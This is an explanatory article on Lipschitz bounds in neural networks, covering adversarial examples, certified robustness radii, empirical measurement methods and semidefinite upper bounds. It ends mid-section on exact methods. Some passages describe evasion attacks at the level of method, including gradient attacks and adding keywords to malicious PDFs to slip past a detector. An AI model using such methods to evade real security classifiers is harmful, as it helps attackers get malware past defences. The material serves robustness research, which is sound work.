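# How machine learning systems amplify small changes, and when Lipschitz bounds fail to limit them

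## What amplification is and what a Lipschitz bound promises

A machine learning model maps an input, such as an image or a row of measurements, to an output, such as a score for each possible class. Amplification is the size of a change in the output divided by the size of the input change that caused it. A Lipschitz bound is a proven upper limit on that ratio. With a bound of 5, an input change of size 0.1, from any starting point and in any direction, can change the output by at most 0.5. The bound is named after Rudolf Lipschitz, a nineteenth-century mathematician at Bonn. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), he wrote down an inequality of this kind in 1864 while studying Fourier series, and later used it to state when a differential equation has exactly one solution.

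Training data and the reward signal that guides a model's training can change as well as inputs, and some models receive their own earlier outputs as inputs. The ratio has the same form in each case, but researchers first worked it out for inputs because of a security problem.

### Adversarial examples

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, by Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), showed how to fool a trained classifier systematically. Earlier attacks applied only to linear classifiers and others with a simple convex geometry. The new method needed only a score with a computable gradient, the direction in which the score changes fastest. The attacker moves the input a small step in the direction that lowers the score of its true class, recomputes the gradient, and repeats until the score stops falling. Whenever the total change exceeds a set limit, the attacker pulls the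 input back within it. The attack continues after the label flips, because otherwise a defender could undo it by shifting the decision threshold slightly. In a test on handwritten digits, the attack turned a "3" into an image that the classifier reliably classified as a "7", though it barely resembled one.

Their more practical target was software that detects malicious PDF files by counting keywords. An attacker can easily add keywords to a PDF, but removing them without breaking the file is hard. Adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear support vector machine, which compares a weighted sum of keyword counts with a threshold. Attackers who had no access to the detector's internals and instead trained a substitute on 100 sample files did only slightly worse.

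Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers. They introduced the term "adversarial example" for an input that a person cannot tell from a legitimate one but that the model gets wrong. Random noise misled their networks far less often than perturbations computed to mislead them, so average behaviour was a poor guide to the worst case. As a partial explanation, they calculated the maximum factor by which each layer of a network can stretch a change, then multiplied the factors together. For AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, the factors for eight layers were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5, 11, 3.12, 4 and 4. Their product is about 793,000, even with the network's normalisation layers left out.

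The weakness persists in newer models. *Do Not Leave a Gap* (2026) describes vision-language models as inheriting and amplifying the vulnerabilities of the image networks inside them. Although researchers use the terms "attack" and "defence", the worst case is a mathematical property of the model and exists even if there is no attacker.

### Norms, constants and directions

To divide one change by another, we need a size for each, and a norm is a rule for assigning one. If each of the 784 pixels in a 28 by 28 image increases by 0.1, the maximum norm of the change is 0.1, the largest change to any single pixel. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the summed squares, 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. The Manhattan norm is the sum of the absolute changes, 78.4. A guarantee for changes "up to 0.5" therefore has no definite meaning without a stated norm. The Euclidean norm is the default from here on.

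A function f satisfies a Lipschitz condition if, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

The Lipschitz constant is the smallest L for which this holds. Any larger number is also a valid Lipschitz bound, tight if it is close to the constant and loose if it is far above it. For a classifier, f has to be the vector of scores, because the label jumps from one class to another at a boundary, and a function that jumps has no Lipschitz constant.

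A function's Lipschitz constant depends on the region of inputs as well as the norm. The function x² has slope 2x, so its constant is 2 between −1 and 1, and 20 between −10 and 10. It has no finite constant over the whole number line. A local Lipschitz constant applies to a stated region, such as a small ball around one input, while the global constant covers every possible input. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) says global bounds are typically too loose to capture meaningful behaviour, but how loose they are depends on the network. *ExLipBaB* (2026) computed exact constants for a small network trained on bicycle-rental data. The constant was 3.61 when every input stayed between −0.2 and 0.2, only 15% below the global value of 4.23, and 4.12 when every input stayed between −0.4 and 0.4.

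The Jacobian is the matrix of partial derivatives of each output with respect to each input. Multiplying it by a very small input change gives, very nearly, the output change. A matrix stretches some directions more than others, and its largest singular value, or spectral norm, is the amplification in the worst direction. Over a convex region (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points), the local Lipschitz constant equals the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian in the region.

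A network can amplify changes much more in the worst direction than in a typical one, which helps explain why random noise did so little to Szegedy's networks. Suppose a layer with 1,000 inputs multiplies changes by 10 along one direction and by 0.1 along the other 999. Its spectral norm is 10. But a change in a random direction usually has only a small component along the direction that is multiplied by 10. Its typical amplification is √((10² + 999 × 0.1²)/1000), or about 0.33, so someone who tests this layer with random noise will conclude that it shrinks changes.

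A gradient at a single point can be misleading in a similar way. In the PDF experiments, neural networks at first looked much more robust than support vector machines because the networks' scores were almost flat around most malicious files, which stalled the gradient attack. Biggio and colleagues then added a term to the attack that pulled each file towards known harmless ones, and the attack reached regions where the score fell.

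### How layers combine

Suppose one layer has Lipschitz constant L₁ and the next has constant L₂. If the input changes by ε, the first layer's output changes by at most L₁ε. The second layer can stretch that change by a factor of at most L₂, so the two layers together have a constant of at most L₁ × L₂. Repeating the argument for every layer shows that the product of all the layers' constants, called the product bound, is a valid Lipschitz bound for the network.

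The factors are often easy to find. If a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, its constant is the spectral norm of that matrix. Adding an offset does not change the constant, because the offset cancels when one output is subtracted from another. Activation functions are fixed nonlinear curves applied between such layers. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) lists their constants as 1 for ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), ¼ for the sigmoid and about 1.13 for GELU. When a network adds two branches together, their constants add. A residual block adds its input to a computed correction, so its bound is 1 plus the constant of the correction.

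A network's Lipschitz constant can grow exponentially with its depth because the layers' constants multiply (*Parseval Networks*, 2017). If each of a hundred layers has a constant of 1.1, the bound allows a change to grow by a factor of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,780. At 1.01 per layer the bound allows a factor of 2.7, and at 0.9 a change must shrink to less than 0.00003 of its original size. A small excess over 1 that hardly matters in one layer can therefore make the bound for the whole network too loose to be useful if every layer has it.

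### From a bound to a certified radius

A classifier picks the class with the highest score. Its margin is that class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, and the prediction stays the same as long as the margin is above zero. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) worked out in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* how fast a change to the input can shrink the margin.

Let the input change have size ε. The whole vector of scores then moves by at most Lε. The costliest way to spend that movement is to lower the winning score and raise one rival's by equal amounts, leaving the other scores alone. If both move by a, the Euclidean length of the movement is √(a² + a²) = √2 · a, so a can be at most Lε/√2. The margin shrinks by 2a, which is at most √2 · Lε. No rival can overtake while this is smaller than the margin, and so the certified radius is

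margin / (√2 · L).

The factor √2 is specific to the Euclidean norm. If we measure both inputs and scores in the maximum norm, the top score can fall by the full Lε while another rises by the same amount, so the factor becomes 2.

Suppose a classifier with L = 4 gives an image scores of 5, 2 and 0.5. The margin is 3, so the certified radius is 3/(√2 × 4), or about 0.53. An input change of that size can move the scores by a Euclidean distance of at most 4 × 0.53 = 2.12. In the worst case, the first score falls by 1.5 and the second rises by 1.5, so they tie at 3.5.

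Multiplying every score by 10 raises the margin to 30 and L to 40, so the radius is still 0.53. But the model appears more confident. Softmax, the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities, gives the top class 94% before the rescaling and almost 100% after it. Practitioners often rescale scores by dividing them by a number called the temperature, and *LiST* (2026) makes explicit how this affects the Lipschitz constant.

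A large margin alone is therefore no evidence of robustness. Brau and colleagues compared two classifiers on one photograph. ResNet-56, a standard network, had a margin of 10.2, which fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network, built so that its constant cannot exceed 1, had a certified radius of 0.24. The formula gives that radius for a margin of about 0.34 when L is 1, and it implies that ResNet-56 has a local constant of at least about 100 near the photograph. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) states more generally that, however large a margin and however low a training loss are required at a point, some classifier meets both requirements and still has an arbitrarily large local constant there.

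To score a whole model, researchers fix a radius and report certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certified radius of at least that size. This is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, since some inputs are safe even though no one has proved it. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound, because an attack may fail to find a small change that causes an error.

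### Repetition

Some systems apply the same map repeatedly, each time to its last output. If the map has Lipschitz constant L, two starting points a distance d apart are at most Lᵏd apart after k rounds. This bound grows with k when L is above 1. When L is below 1, the map is a contraction, so repeating it shrinks every difference towards zero, and under mild conditions all starting points converge to the same fixed point.

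After 1,000 rounds, an initial difference of 0.001 shrinks to less than 0.00000005 if the Lipschitz constant is 0.99, but it can grow to about 21 if the constant is 1.01. Measurements of the two maps would look much the same after one round.

New disturbances behave the same way. If every round adds an error of size e, the accumulated error under a contraction never exceeds e + Le + L²e + …, which sums to e/(1 − L). That is ten times e when L is 0.9 and a hundred times e when L is 0.99. When L is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit, but the actual error may not. A map with a constant of 1.01, for example, may stretch differences only in a region that the system soon leaves. So although a constant below 1 proves stability, a constant above 1 doesn't show whether the system is stable. Brau and colleagues give an example from audio software that simulates analogue circuits, where one family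 of methods repeats a calculation until it settles and needs a contraction to guarantee that it will.

### Three ways a bound can fail

Some functions have no finite Lipschitz bound. The function x² has none over the whole number line because its amplification grows with the size of the input. The same is true of the attention layers in language models, which multiply parts of the input by one another. Limiting the inputs to a bounded region usually restores a finite bound, and Luo and colleagues collect several such bounds for attention.

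A bound can also be far larger than the true Lipschitz constant. The product bound assumes that each layer's worst direction lines up with the next layer's worst direction. If one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the reverse, the product bound is 4, but the two layers together change nothing and their constant is 1. In an ordinarily trained image classifier, Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that their layer-by-layer bound was about 40 times the global constant. With AlexNet's bound of 793,000, a margin of 10 would give a certified radius of about 0.000009, far smaller than the 0.004 change produced by shifting one pixel by a single grey level out of 255. Szegedy and colleagues noted when they published their bounds that a large bound does not prove that adversarial examples exist, although a small one rules them out.

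The hardest failure to notice is a correct bound on the wrong quantity. If an image of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, shifts sideways by one pixel, it looks almost the same to a person, but every pixel flips. In a 28 by 28 image, the Euclidean change is 28, so a certificate with a radius of 0.24 doesn't cover the shift. The bound also doesn't show whether a prediction is correct. If a model is confidently wrong about an input, its certificate guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the surrounding ball. Calculating the bound more tightly solves neither problem, and the only remedy is to bound a different quantity.

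A large Lipschitz bound has not failed if it is tight. When the size of a change is the number of keywords added or removed, the Lipschitz constant of the linear PDF detector is its largest weight, which anyone with the model can read off. The attack put its additions on the largest weight it could use, and the detector was as fragile as the constant indicated.

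## Measuring how much a trained model amplifies an input change

It is easy to calculate a linear detector's Lipschitz constant from its weights, but hard to calculate a deep network's. Measuring how much the network amplifies a particular input change is much easier. The constant is the largest amplification that any input change can cause, so every measured amplification is a lower bound on it. Finding input changes that the network amplifies nearly that much is difficult.

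### Power iteration at a single input

For very small changes around one input, the worst amplification is the spectral norm of the Jacobian. If the output is a single number, such as the difference between two class scores, the Jacobian has one row and its norm is the length of the gradient. One backward pass, the calculation that finds gradients during training, computes it. Computing the Jacobian for ten scores takes ten backward passes. But some models have outputs as large as their inputs. *Conditioning Matters* (2026), a study of image editing with diffusion models, describes Jacobians with tens of thousands of rows and columns as impossible to store.

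Power iteration finds the norm without building the matrix. Standard software can multiply the Jacobian J, or its transpose Jᵀ, by a vector at roughly the cost of a pass through the network. The tester proceeds as follows:

1. Pick a random input direction v of length 1.
2. Compute Jv, the output change per unit of movement along v.
3. Multiply the result by Jᵀ, which gives a new input direction.
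4. Rescale that direction to length 1 and go back to step 2.
5. Stop when the length of Jv settles. That length is the estimate.

*MIMFlow* (2026) writes one round of power iteration as v ← JᵀJv / ‖JᵀJv‖. Before normalization, each round multiplies the component of v along each singular direction by the square of its singular value, so v turns toward the direction with the largest value. If the two largest singular values are 10 and 5, the first component grows relative to the second by a factor of 4 per round, or about a million over ten rounds. If they are 10 and 9.9, ten rounds barely separate the two directions, but the estimate of the largest singular value is still close to 10.

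*When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026) used ten rounds, or about twenty multiplications per input, and switched off a reduced-precision mode because small rounding errors affected the results. As a check, it multiplied the final output direction by Jᵀ. The length of the resulting vector should equal the estimate, and the two agreed to within 1.3%.

Stopping early makes the estimate too small, because no unit vector is stretched by more than the spectral norm. The estimate is still a valid lower limit. But, as Brau and colleagues point out, a certified radius calculated from it will be too large, because the formula divides by the estimate.

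### The largest norm over a dataset

A Jacobian norm at one input gives no information about the norm at another. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, therefore calculated the norm at every training example and kept the largest. On ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labelled photographs, this would require computing 1.2 million Jacobians, each with 1,000 by 150,528 entries. They estimated that measuring a single saved copy of ResNet50, a standard image network, would take almost as much computation as training it. They therefore used 200,000 of the photographs and found that the choice of sample made little difference.

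A tester could instead take pairs of examples and divide the output difference by the input difference. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the dataset's size, and the result is a weaker lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, because the slope between two distant points averages over steep and flat stretches. In one small network, Khromov and Singh got 8.8 from pairs and 19.4 from Jacobians. Averages and percentiles also understate the worst case. *Conditioning Matters* reports the 95th percentile of its estimates as the Lipschitz constant, so about one in twenty of those estimates exceeds the reported figure.

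To test how close the largest norm comes to the true constant, Khromov and Singh trained a classifier with only two inputs, so that they could cover the whole input region with a million sample points. The training examples gave a lower limit of 135.8, the dense sample gave 144.2, and the product bound was 389.1. The function was steepest near the boundaries between classes, and the training examples lay close to those boundaries.

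Nobody can cover a 150,528-dimensional space in the same way. For ResNet18 on ImageNet, researchers took the 1,000 photographs with the highest norms, blended them into a million new images and measured the norms of those. The norms rose by less than a factor of two. This is good evidence that the model is not much steeper at blends of photographs than at the photographs themselves, but most small changes to a photograph do not produce such blends.

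### Searching for the nearest change of class

The most direct measurement for a classifier is the size of the smallest input change that flips the predicted class. A typical search follows the gradient step by step, as the attack by Biggio and colleagues did, but adjusts the distance limit as it goes. Whenever the class flips, the tester records how far the changed input is from the original, then moves it closer. Otherwise the tester allows a larger distance. The steps shrink as the search continues, and the result is the smallest recorded distance.

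*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 such methods. Each implementation was allowed 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, enough for about 1,000 steps with one of each, and most of the best methods used nearly all of them. A score of 100% meant a method always matched the smallest change any of the methods had found. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the best method for the Euclidean norm scored 92.9% and the worst scored 22.6%.

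Two versions of the same method can differ almost as much. On ImageNet, one implementation of the APGD method scored 95.9% and its inventors' code scored 36.2%; the two used different loss functions by default. A tester using the weaker version would have concluded that the models were much more robust than they are. No method reached 100%, so it is safer to run several and keep the smallest distance found for each image, though a smaller one may still exist.

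A change that flips the model's prediction also gives a lower limit on the Lipschitz constant, L. By the formula for the certified radius, if a change of size r brings the margin to zero, L is at least margin/(√2 · r). This calculation gives the figure of about 100 for the ResNet-56 that Brau and colleagues tested. They found the flip at a distance of about 0.07 by moving from the photograph in the direction in which the margin initially fell fastest. A full search might have found a flip at a shorter distance, which would raise the lower limit.

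This measurement shows that an input change of about 0.07 or smaller makes the ResNet-56 fail on that photograph, while the certificate for the 1-Lipschitz network guarantees that no change smaller than 0.24 can make it fail. The 1-Lipschitz network is therefore more robust on that photograph, which the margins alone could not show.

### Why random noise misleads

Testing a model with random noise instead of gradients underestimates how far an input change of a given size can move the output. Let a linear model with d inputs have the score w · x + b, and let the input move a distance ε. The score changes most, by ε‖w‖, when the input moves along w. The squared components of a random direction u of length 1 add up to 1, so each averages 1/d. The typical size of w · u is therefore ‖w‖/√d, and random noise moves the score about √d times less than the worst change of the same size.

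A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values. If the margin is 1 and its gradient has length 10, a change of size 0.1 in the worst direction is enough to flip the class. With values from 0 to 1, that change typically shifts each value by 0.0018, less than half of one grey level out of 255. Random noise typically has to be √3,072, or about 55, times larger to flip the class. That is a size of 5.5, or about 25 grey levels per value, which is easily visible.

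Trying more random directions hardly helps, because in this model fewer than one in 50 million lowers the margin by at least a tenth as much as the worst direction does.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves the √d gap for linear classifiers. In *Robustness of classifiers* (2016), Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard extended it to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundaries are nearly flat. They also studied partly random changes, where an attacker picks the worst direction within a random subspace of m dimensions. To alter the classification, such a change has to be about √(d/m) times as large as the smallest change that would do so in any direction, which is only 10 times as large when m is 1% of d. In four image networks, the average distances they measured were within 10% of this prediction, even when m was 1% of d.

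Passing a noise test is weak evidence that a model will withstand structured disturbances, even accidental ones. For a CIFAR-10 image, optimising over combinations of 31 random directions gets much closer to the worst case than testing 31 random directions separately.

### CLEVER and gradient masking

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, tried to estimate the safe distance itself from samples. Their score, CLEVER, uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. If the largest value in a random sample approaches a limiting distribution as the sample grows, that distribution belongs to one of three families. One of them, the reverse Weibull, has a finite upper endpoint, and a local Lipschitz constant is the upper endpoint for gradient lengths.

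To calculate the CLEVER score for an image and one rival class, the tester draws 1,024 random points from a ball around the image, computes the gradient of the difference between the two class scores at each point, and keeps the largest gradient length. After 500 batches, the tester fits a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima and takes its upper end as the local Lipschitz constant. The CLEVER score is the score difference at the image divided by this constant, capped at the radius of the ball. The procedure computes 512,000 gradients for each image and rival class, several hundred times as many as a search does.

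For ResNet-50 with randomly chosen rival classes, the average score was 0.30, while an attack needed an average change of 0.65. The score should be the smaller number, since it estimates a safe distance. But for Inception-v3, another image network, with the least likely class as the rival, the score was wrong on 25% of the images because it exceeded the size of a successful attack. Weng and colleagues describe the excess as fairly small.

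Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, showed that the error can be arbitrarily large. If every input value is rounded to one of 255 levels before it reaches a fragile network, the network stays about as fragile, but its output now changes only in steps and is flat almost everywhere. The gradients at randomly chosen points are therefore practically always zero, and the network appears perfectly robust. This is an example of gradient masking, which is anything that makes a model's gradients useless without making the model robust.

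CLEVER is meant for functions that have a Lipschitz constant, and a staircase function has none. Goodfellow answered this objection by replacing each jump with a very steep ramp, which gives the function a finite constant. Narrowing the ramps makes the chance of sampling one as small as desired. Rounding errors inside a computer can produce the same effect by accident, with no warning to the user. Goodfellow concluded that CLEVER's estimate of a bound can't be treated as a bound.

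Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that CLEVER is for designers who can see inside their own model. Such a designer can round the input, compute the network's gradient at the rounded input, and use it as the gradient for the original input. They tested this on 100 ImageNet photographs with a 121-layer network. For the runner-up class, the average score was 0.142 without masking, 0.102 with coarse rounding and 0.115 with JPEG compression, so masking no longer raised the score.

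The reply addresses only masking that the tester knows about, a case Goodfellow had already conceded. The objection about unnoticed failures still stands, as does the Inception-v3 result, where nobody had added a masking layer. Masking also makes Jacobian norms and gradient searches unreliable, but the consequence is milder. A Jacobian norm of zero is a valid but useless lower bound on amplification, whereas the same zero produces a CLEVER score that indicates the model is safe.

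### How the measurements change during training

A measurement applies to only one saved copy of a model, because amplification can change during training. Khromov and Singh tracked the largest Jacobian norm (a lower bound) and the product bound (an upper bound) while training fully connected networks on a small synthetic dataset. In a network 256 units wide, the lower bound grew by a factor of 63 during training and the upper bound by a factor of 66. In a network 65,536 units wide, the factors were 40 and 10. Growth can also continue for a long time. In one run, the lower bound rose from 9.9 after 10,000 passes through the data to 19.4 after 50,000.

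Larger networks don't necessarily amplify changes more. In experiments on image networks of increasing width, the lower and upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant both rose until the network was just large enough to fit its training data, then fell. For ResNet50, the upper bound was about 10²⁷ before training, and the gap between the two bounds reached about 40 orders of magnitude.

Later theory suggests that, at least before training, the lower bound is the more accurate estimate of the Lipschitz constant. In *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025) studied networks with random weights and no bias terms. In the Euclidean norm, the size of the gradient at a single arbitrary point is, with high probability, within a logarithmic factor of the true constant. But their matching upper and lower bounds assume extremely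 wide layers. For a ten-layer network with 3,072 inputs, the condition requires roughly ten billion units per layer, up to a constant factor.

Trained networks are harder to analyse. In 2025, Luo and colleagues modelled training as a random process to predict how an upper bound built from spectral norms will change. They still call the evolution of Lipschitz continuity during training an open problem. If the gap is as large as ResNet50's, we may learn little about the Lipschitz constant from a good prediction of the upper bound.

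### What a lower limit can decide

A lower limit is enough to reject a model or refute a guarantee. If an application has to tolerate changes of size 0.1 and someone finds a change of size 0.07 that causes an error, the model fails the requirement, however crude the search was. If a supplier states that a network is 1-Lipschitz, but power iteration gives 1.2 at even one input and the excess is too large to be rounding error, either the statement or the code behind it is wrong.

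A lower bound can also be used to work out how much a better upper bound could help. In the two-input example, the lower bound was 135.8 and the product bound was 389.1, so no valid upper bound could improve on the product bound by more than a factor of 2.9.

A lower bound cannot justify approving a model, because a failed search may have missed a steep region. If a search takes longer to succeed on one model than on another, the first model may be more robust, or its gradients may just be less useful to that search. To establish that a model is safe within some distance, a tester needs a proven upper bound.

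## Computing an upper bound and judging how loose it is

A tester who needs a proven upper bound for an already trained network has four kinds of method to choose from. They differ in how much of the network they take into account. The product bound uses only the size of each weight matrix, while exact methods keep track of which neurons can be on at the same time. (A ReLU neuron is on when its input is positive and off, with an output of 0, when its input is negative.)

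| Method | Idea | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product bound | Multiply the layers' Lipschitz constants | One spectral norm per layer, often well under a second | A global bound, often very loose |
| Semidefinite programming | Combine the limits on every activation's slope into one proof | From seconds to more than an hour | A global bound, usually tighter |
| Exact search | Search the on/off patterns of the neurons for the steepest | Exponential in the worst case | The exact constant of a small network |
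| Local propagation | Calculate the range of each neuron over a small region, then limit the slopes | About as much as a few passes through the network, for the simplest versions | A bound for that region only |

### What NP-hardness rules out

No efficient algorithm is likely to make this choice unnecessary. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, cite a 2018 proof by Virmaux and Scaman that computing the exact constant in the Euclidean norm is NP-hard. Unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can compute the exact constant for every network in time that grows only as a power of the network's size.

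Approximating the Lipschitz constant is also hard. Jordan and Dimakis proved that, for the Manhattan and maximum norms, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a certain factor of the constant, and that this factor grows almost in proportion to the size of the network. Their proof assumes the exponential time hypothesis, which is somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP.

Both results concern the worst-case network. A fast method can still return a valid upper bound, and that bound may be tight for a particular network. Exact computation remains possible for small networks. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that an algorithm can also compute a local constant in polynomial time, to any desired accuracy, if the region is small enough. But no fast method can guarantee a close bound for every network, so the tester has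 to judge how loose the bound is after computing it.

### Why the product bound is loose

Kuang and colleagues report that, in published comparisons, the product bound is too high by factors of 10² to more than 10²⁰. They show that the bound is almost always tight for a single layer, consisting of a weight matrix, a bias and an activation. The looseness starts when an activation has weight matrices on both sides, and they describe four causes of it.

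Dead neurons are the simplest example of how the product bound can be loose. Let one neuron compute y = ReLU(1000x) and the next compute z = ReLU(−1000y). Each step has a Lipschitz constant of 1,000, so the product bound is 10⁶. But y is never negative, so −1000y is never positive. This makes z equal to 0 for every x, so the true constant is 0.

A dead neuron can be much harder to spot in a deep network. Kuang and colleagues construct a neuron that multiplies changes by a million, but only while an earlier neuron's value lies in a certain interval. If some input puts it there, the network's Lipschitz constant is a million times larger than if none can. To find out, we have to know which values the earlier neuron can reach, and that depends on every layer before it.

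The second cause is biases, the offsets that neurons add to their inputs. A bias doesn't affect its layer's constant but can change the constant of the whole network. Suppose 100 ReLU neurons all receive the same number x, and the network adds 50 of their outputs and subtracts the other 50. The weights into the neurons are 100 ones, and the weights out of them are 50 ones and 50 minus ones, so both sets have a spectral norm of √100 = 10. The product bound is therefore 100, whatever the biases are.

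If all the biases are equal, the two halves cancel and the output is always 0. Suppose instead that the added neurons have a bias of 1 and the subtracted neurons have a bias of −1. Then only the added neurons are on between x = −1 and x = 1, so the output changes 50 times as fast as x there. Changing only the biases therefore raises the true Lipschitz constant from 0 to 50.

The third cause is rescaling, which changes the weights without changing the function. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 1,000 and dividing its outgoing weights by 1,000 leaves the network's output the same, but it can increase the product bound. For example, suppose a layer has two neurons, and its incoming and outgoing weight matrices are both the identity, which has a norm of 1. Rescaling one neuron this way raises the incoming matrix's norm to 1,000. The outgoing matrix's norm stays at 1 because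 the other neuron's weights haven't changed, so the product bound rises from 1 to 1,000. Larger factors can make the bound as large as we like.

*Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) shows that the choice between two equivalent ways of writing a network can matter just as much. It builds ReLU networks that approximate x² and whose exact Lipschitz constants can be computed. If a component of these networks is written one way, one of the bounds the paper compares is exact. If it is written the other way, that bound grows linearly as the networks grow, and all the others grow exponentially.

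Rescaling can also help the tester, who can search for the scales that make the product bound smallest. Kuang and colleagues tried this on a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained on the MNIST handwritten digits. Rescaling alone reduced the product bound from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds, while ECLipsE, a semidefinite method, reached 17.88 in 4 minutes 46 seconds. Rescaling therefore achieved 54% of ECLipsE's improvement in about a ninth of the time. For an image with a margin of 10, the certified radius would be 0.26 with the original bound, 0.32 after rescaling and 0.40 with ECLipsE. They also report that the gap between rescaling and the semidefinite methods almost disappears for networks trained with an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately.

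The last cause is ill-conditioned layers, which stretch some directions much more than others, like the earlier pair of layers that undo each other's doubling and halving. The product bound is 4 for one such pair and about a million for ten pairs in a row, although the output still equals the input. When the stretched directions are mixtures of several neurons, rescaling the neurons one at a time can't fully tighten the bound. Kuang and colleagues prove that, for a linear network that computes the identity, the product bound is tight exactly when every layer stretches all directions equally. Penalizing the product bound during training pushes the layers towards this equal stretching.

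These constructions prove that each cause can make the bound arbitrarily loose, but they don't show how much each one contributes in an ordinary trained network. The only measurement is for rescaling, on a small network.

### How semidefinite methods use monotonicity

ReLU, the sigmoid and many other activations never decrease, but the product bound doesn't use this fact, as *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024) points out. The bound assumes only that an activation's output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input, which can also be true of a decreasing function.

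The function ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x) has a product bound of √13 × √2, or about 5.1, but 3 is also a valid bound. Suppose x increases by h, changing ReLU(3x) by p and ReLU(2x) by q. Because ReLU never decreases, p lies between 0 and 3h and q lies between 0 and 2h, so their difference is at most 3h in size. If we knew only that p is at most 3h and q at most 2h in size, they could have opposite signs, and the output could change by 5h.

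Semidefinite programming finds arguments like this one for whole networks. The statement that p lies between 0 and 3h is equivalent to p(3h − p) ≥ 0, and the statement about q is equivalent to q(2h − q) ≥ 0. A single line of algebra then proves the bound:

9h² − (p − q)² = 2p(3h − p) + 3q(2h − q) + (3h − p − q)² + q².

No term on the right can be negative, so (p − q)² is at most 9h². The hard part is finding the multipliers 2 and 3.

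*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) calls its version of this method LipSDP. It writes one inequality for each neuron and gives each inequality a nonnegative multiplier. The solver then looks for the smallest bound for which the leftover part, here (3h − p − q)² + q², is never negative. This requirement is a condition on one large matrix, so standard semidefinite solvers can do the minimisation. A version with one multiplier per layer needs less computation, but its bound is looser and, unlike the per-neuron version, it is vulnerable to rescaling.

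Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed a version of LipSDP with multipliers for pairs of neurons, but it is invalid because it assumes that equal changes in two neurons' inputs produce equal changes in their outputs. If one ReLU's input rises from 0 to 1 and another's rises from −1 to 0, the first output rises by 1 and the second stays at 0. Readers should check that a LipSDP figure comes from the per-neuron or per-layer version.

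Computing time rises steeply with the size of the network. In *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) tested networks of 30 to 70 layers, on which the standard versions of LipSDP exceeded the one-hour limit. They therefore ran LipSDP on blocks of ten layers and multiplied the results, which brings back some of the product bound's looseness.

ECLipsE, published in 2024, solves a small problem for each layer in turn. After each layer, it passes on a matrix that limits how far the neurons' values can move in each direction for a given change to the input. If the earlier layers can barely move those values in the direction that the next layer amplifies most, that direction adds little to the bound. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of layers, and a faster version replaces each small problem with a formula.

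A solver's output proves a bound only if its multipliers satisfy the condition, and rounding errors sometimes make them violate it. Xu and Sivaranjani's 2025 method checks the condition at every layer and uses a simpler calculation if the check fails.

Loop transformation also exploits monotonicity, but takes much less computation than LipSDP. *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* places it between the product bound and LipSDP. The method splits each activation into a straight line and a remainder. ReLU, for example, can be split into v/2 + |v|/2. In the example above, the straight parts combine to (3x − 2x)/2 = x/2, which has a constant of 0.5. The remainders have half the original product bound, or 2.55. The total is 3.05, close to LipSDP's 3, and calculating it requires no solver.

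But the true constant in this example is 1, because both neurons switch on at x = 0 and the function is ReLU(x). LipSDP's inequalities contain only differences between values, so the biases cancel. Its bound must therefore also cover the case where one neuron is on while the other is off.

For the network of 100 neurons, LipSDP's bound is 50 whatever the biases are, which is half the product bound. It is exact when the biases separate the two groups of neurons, but infinitely loose when all the biases are equal, because the true constant is then 0. For the dead neuron, LipSDP returns 10⁶, the same as the product bound, since either ReLU could have a slope of 1 on its own. Kuang and colleagues show that ignoring biases can loosen the bound by a factor proportional to the number of neurons in each layer, so the looseness can grow exponentially with depth. They cite work from October 2026 by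 Biertümpfel, Hu and Seiler that reduces some of this looseness by wrapping an exponential-time search around a semidefinite program.

LipSDP also needs activations whose slopes stay within a fixed range and that act on each neuron separately. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) extends it to other activations, including MaxMin, which sorts the values within each pair of neurons.

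### Exact methods on small networks

As long as no ReLU switches on or off, a ReLU network is linear and its gradient stays the same. A network with 60 hidden neurons has up to 2⁶⁰ on/off patterns, or about 10¹⁸, although inputs produce only some of them. An exact method has to find the pattern with the largest gradient without checking every pattern.

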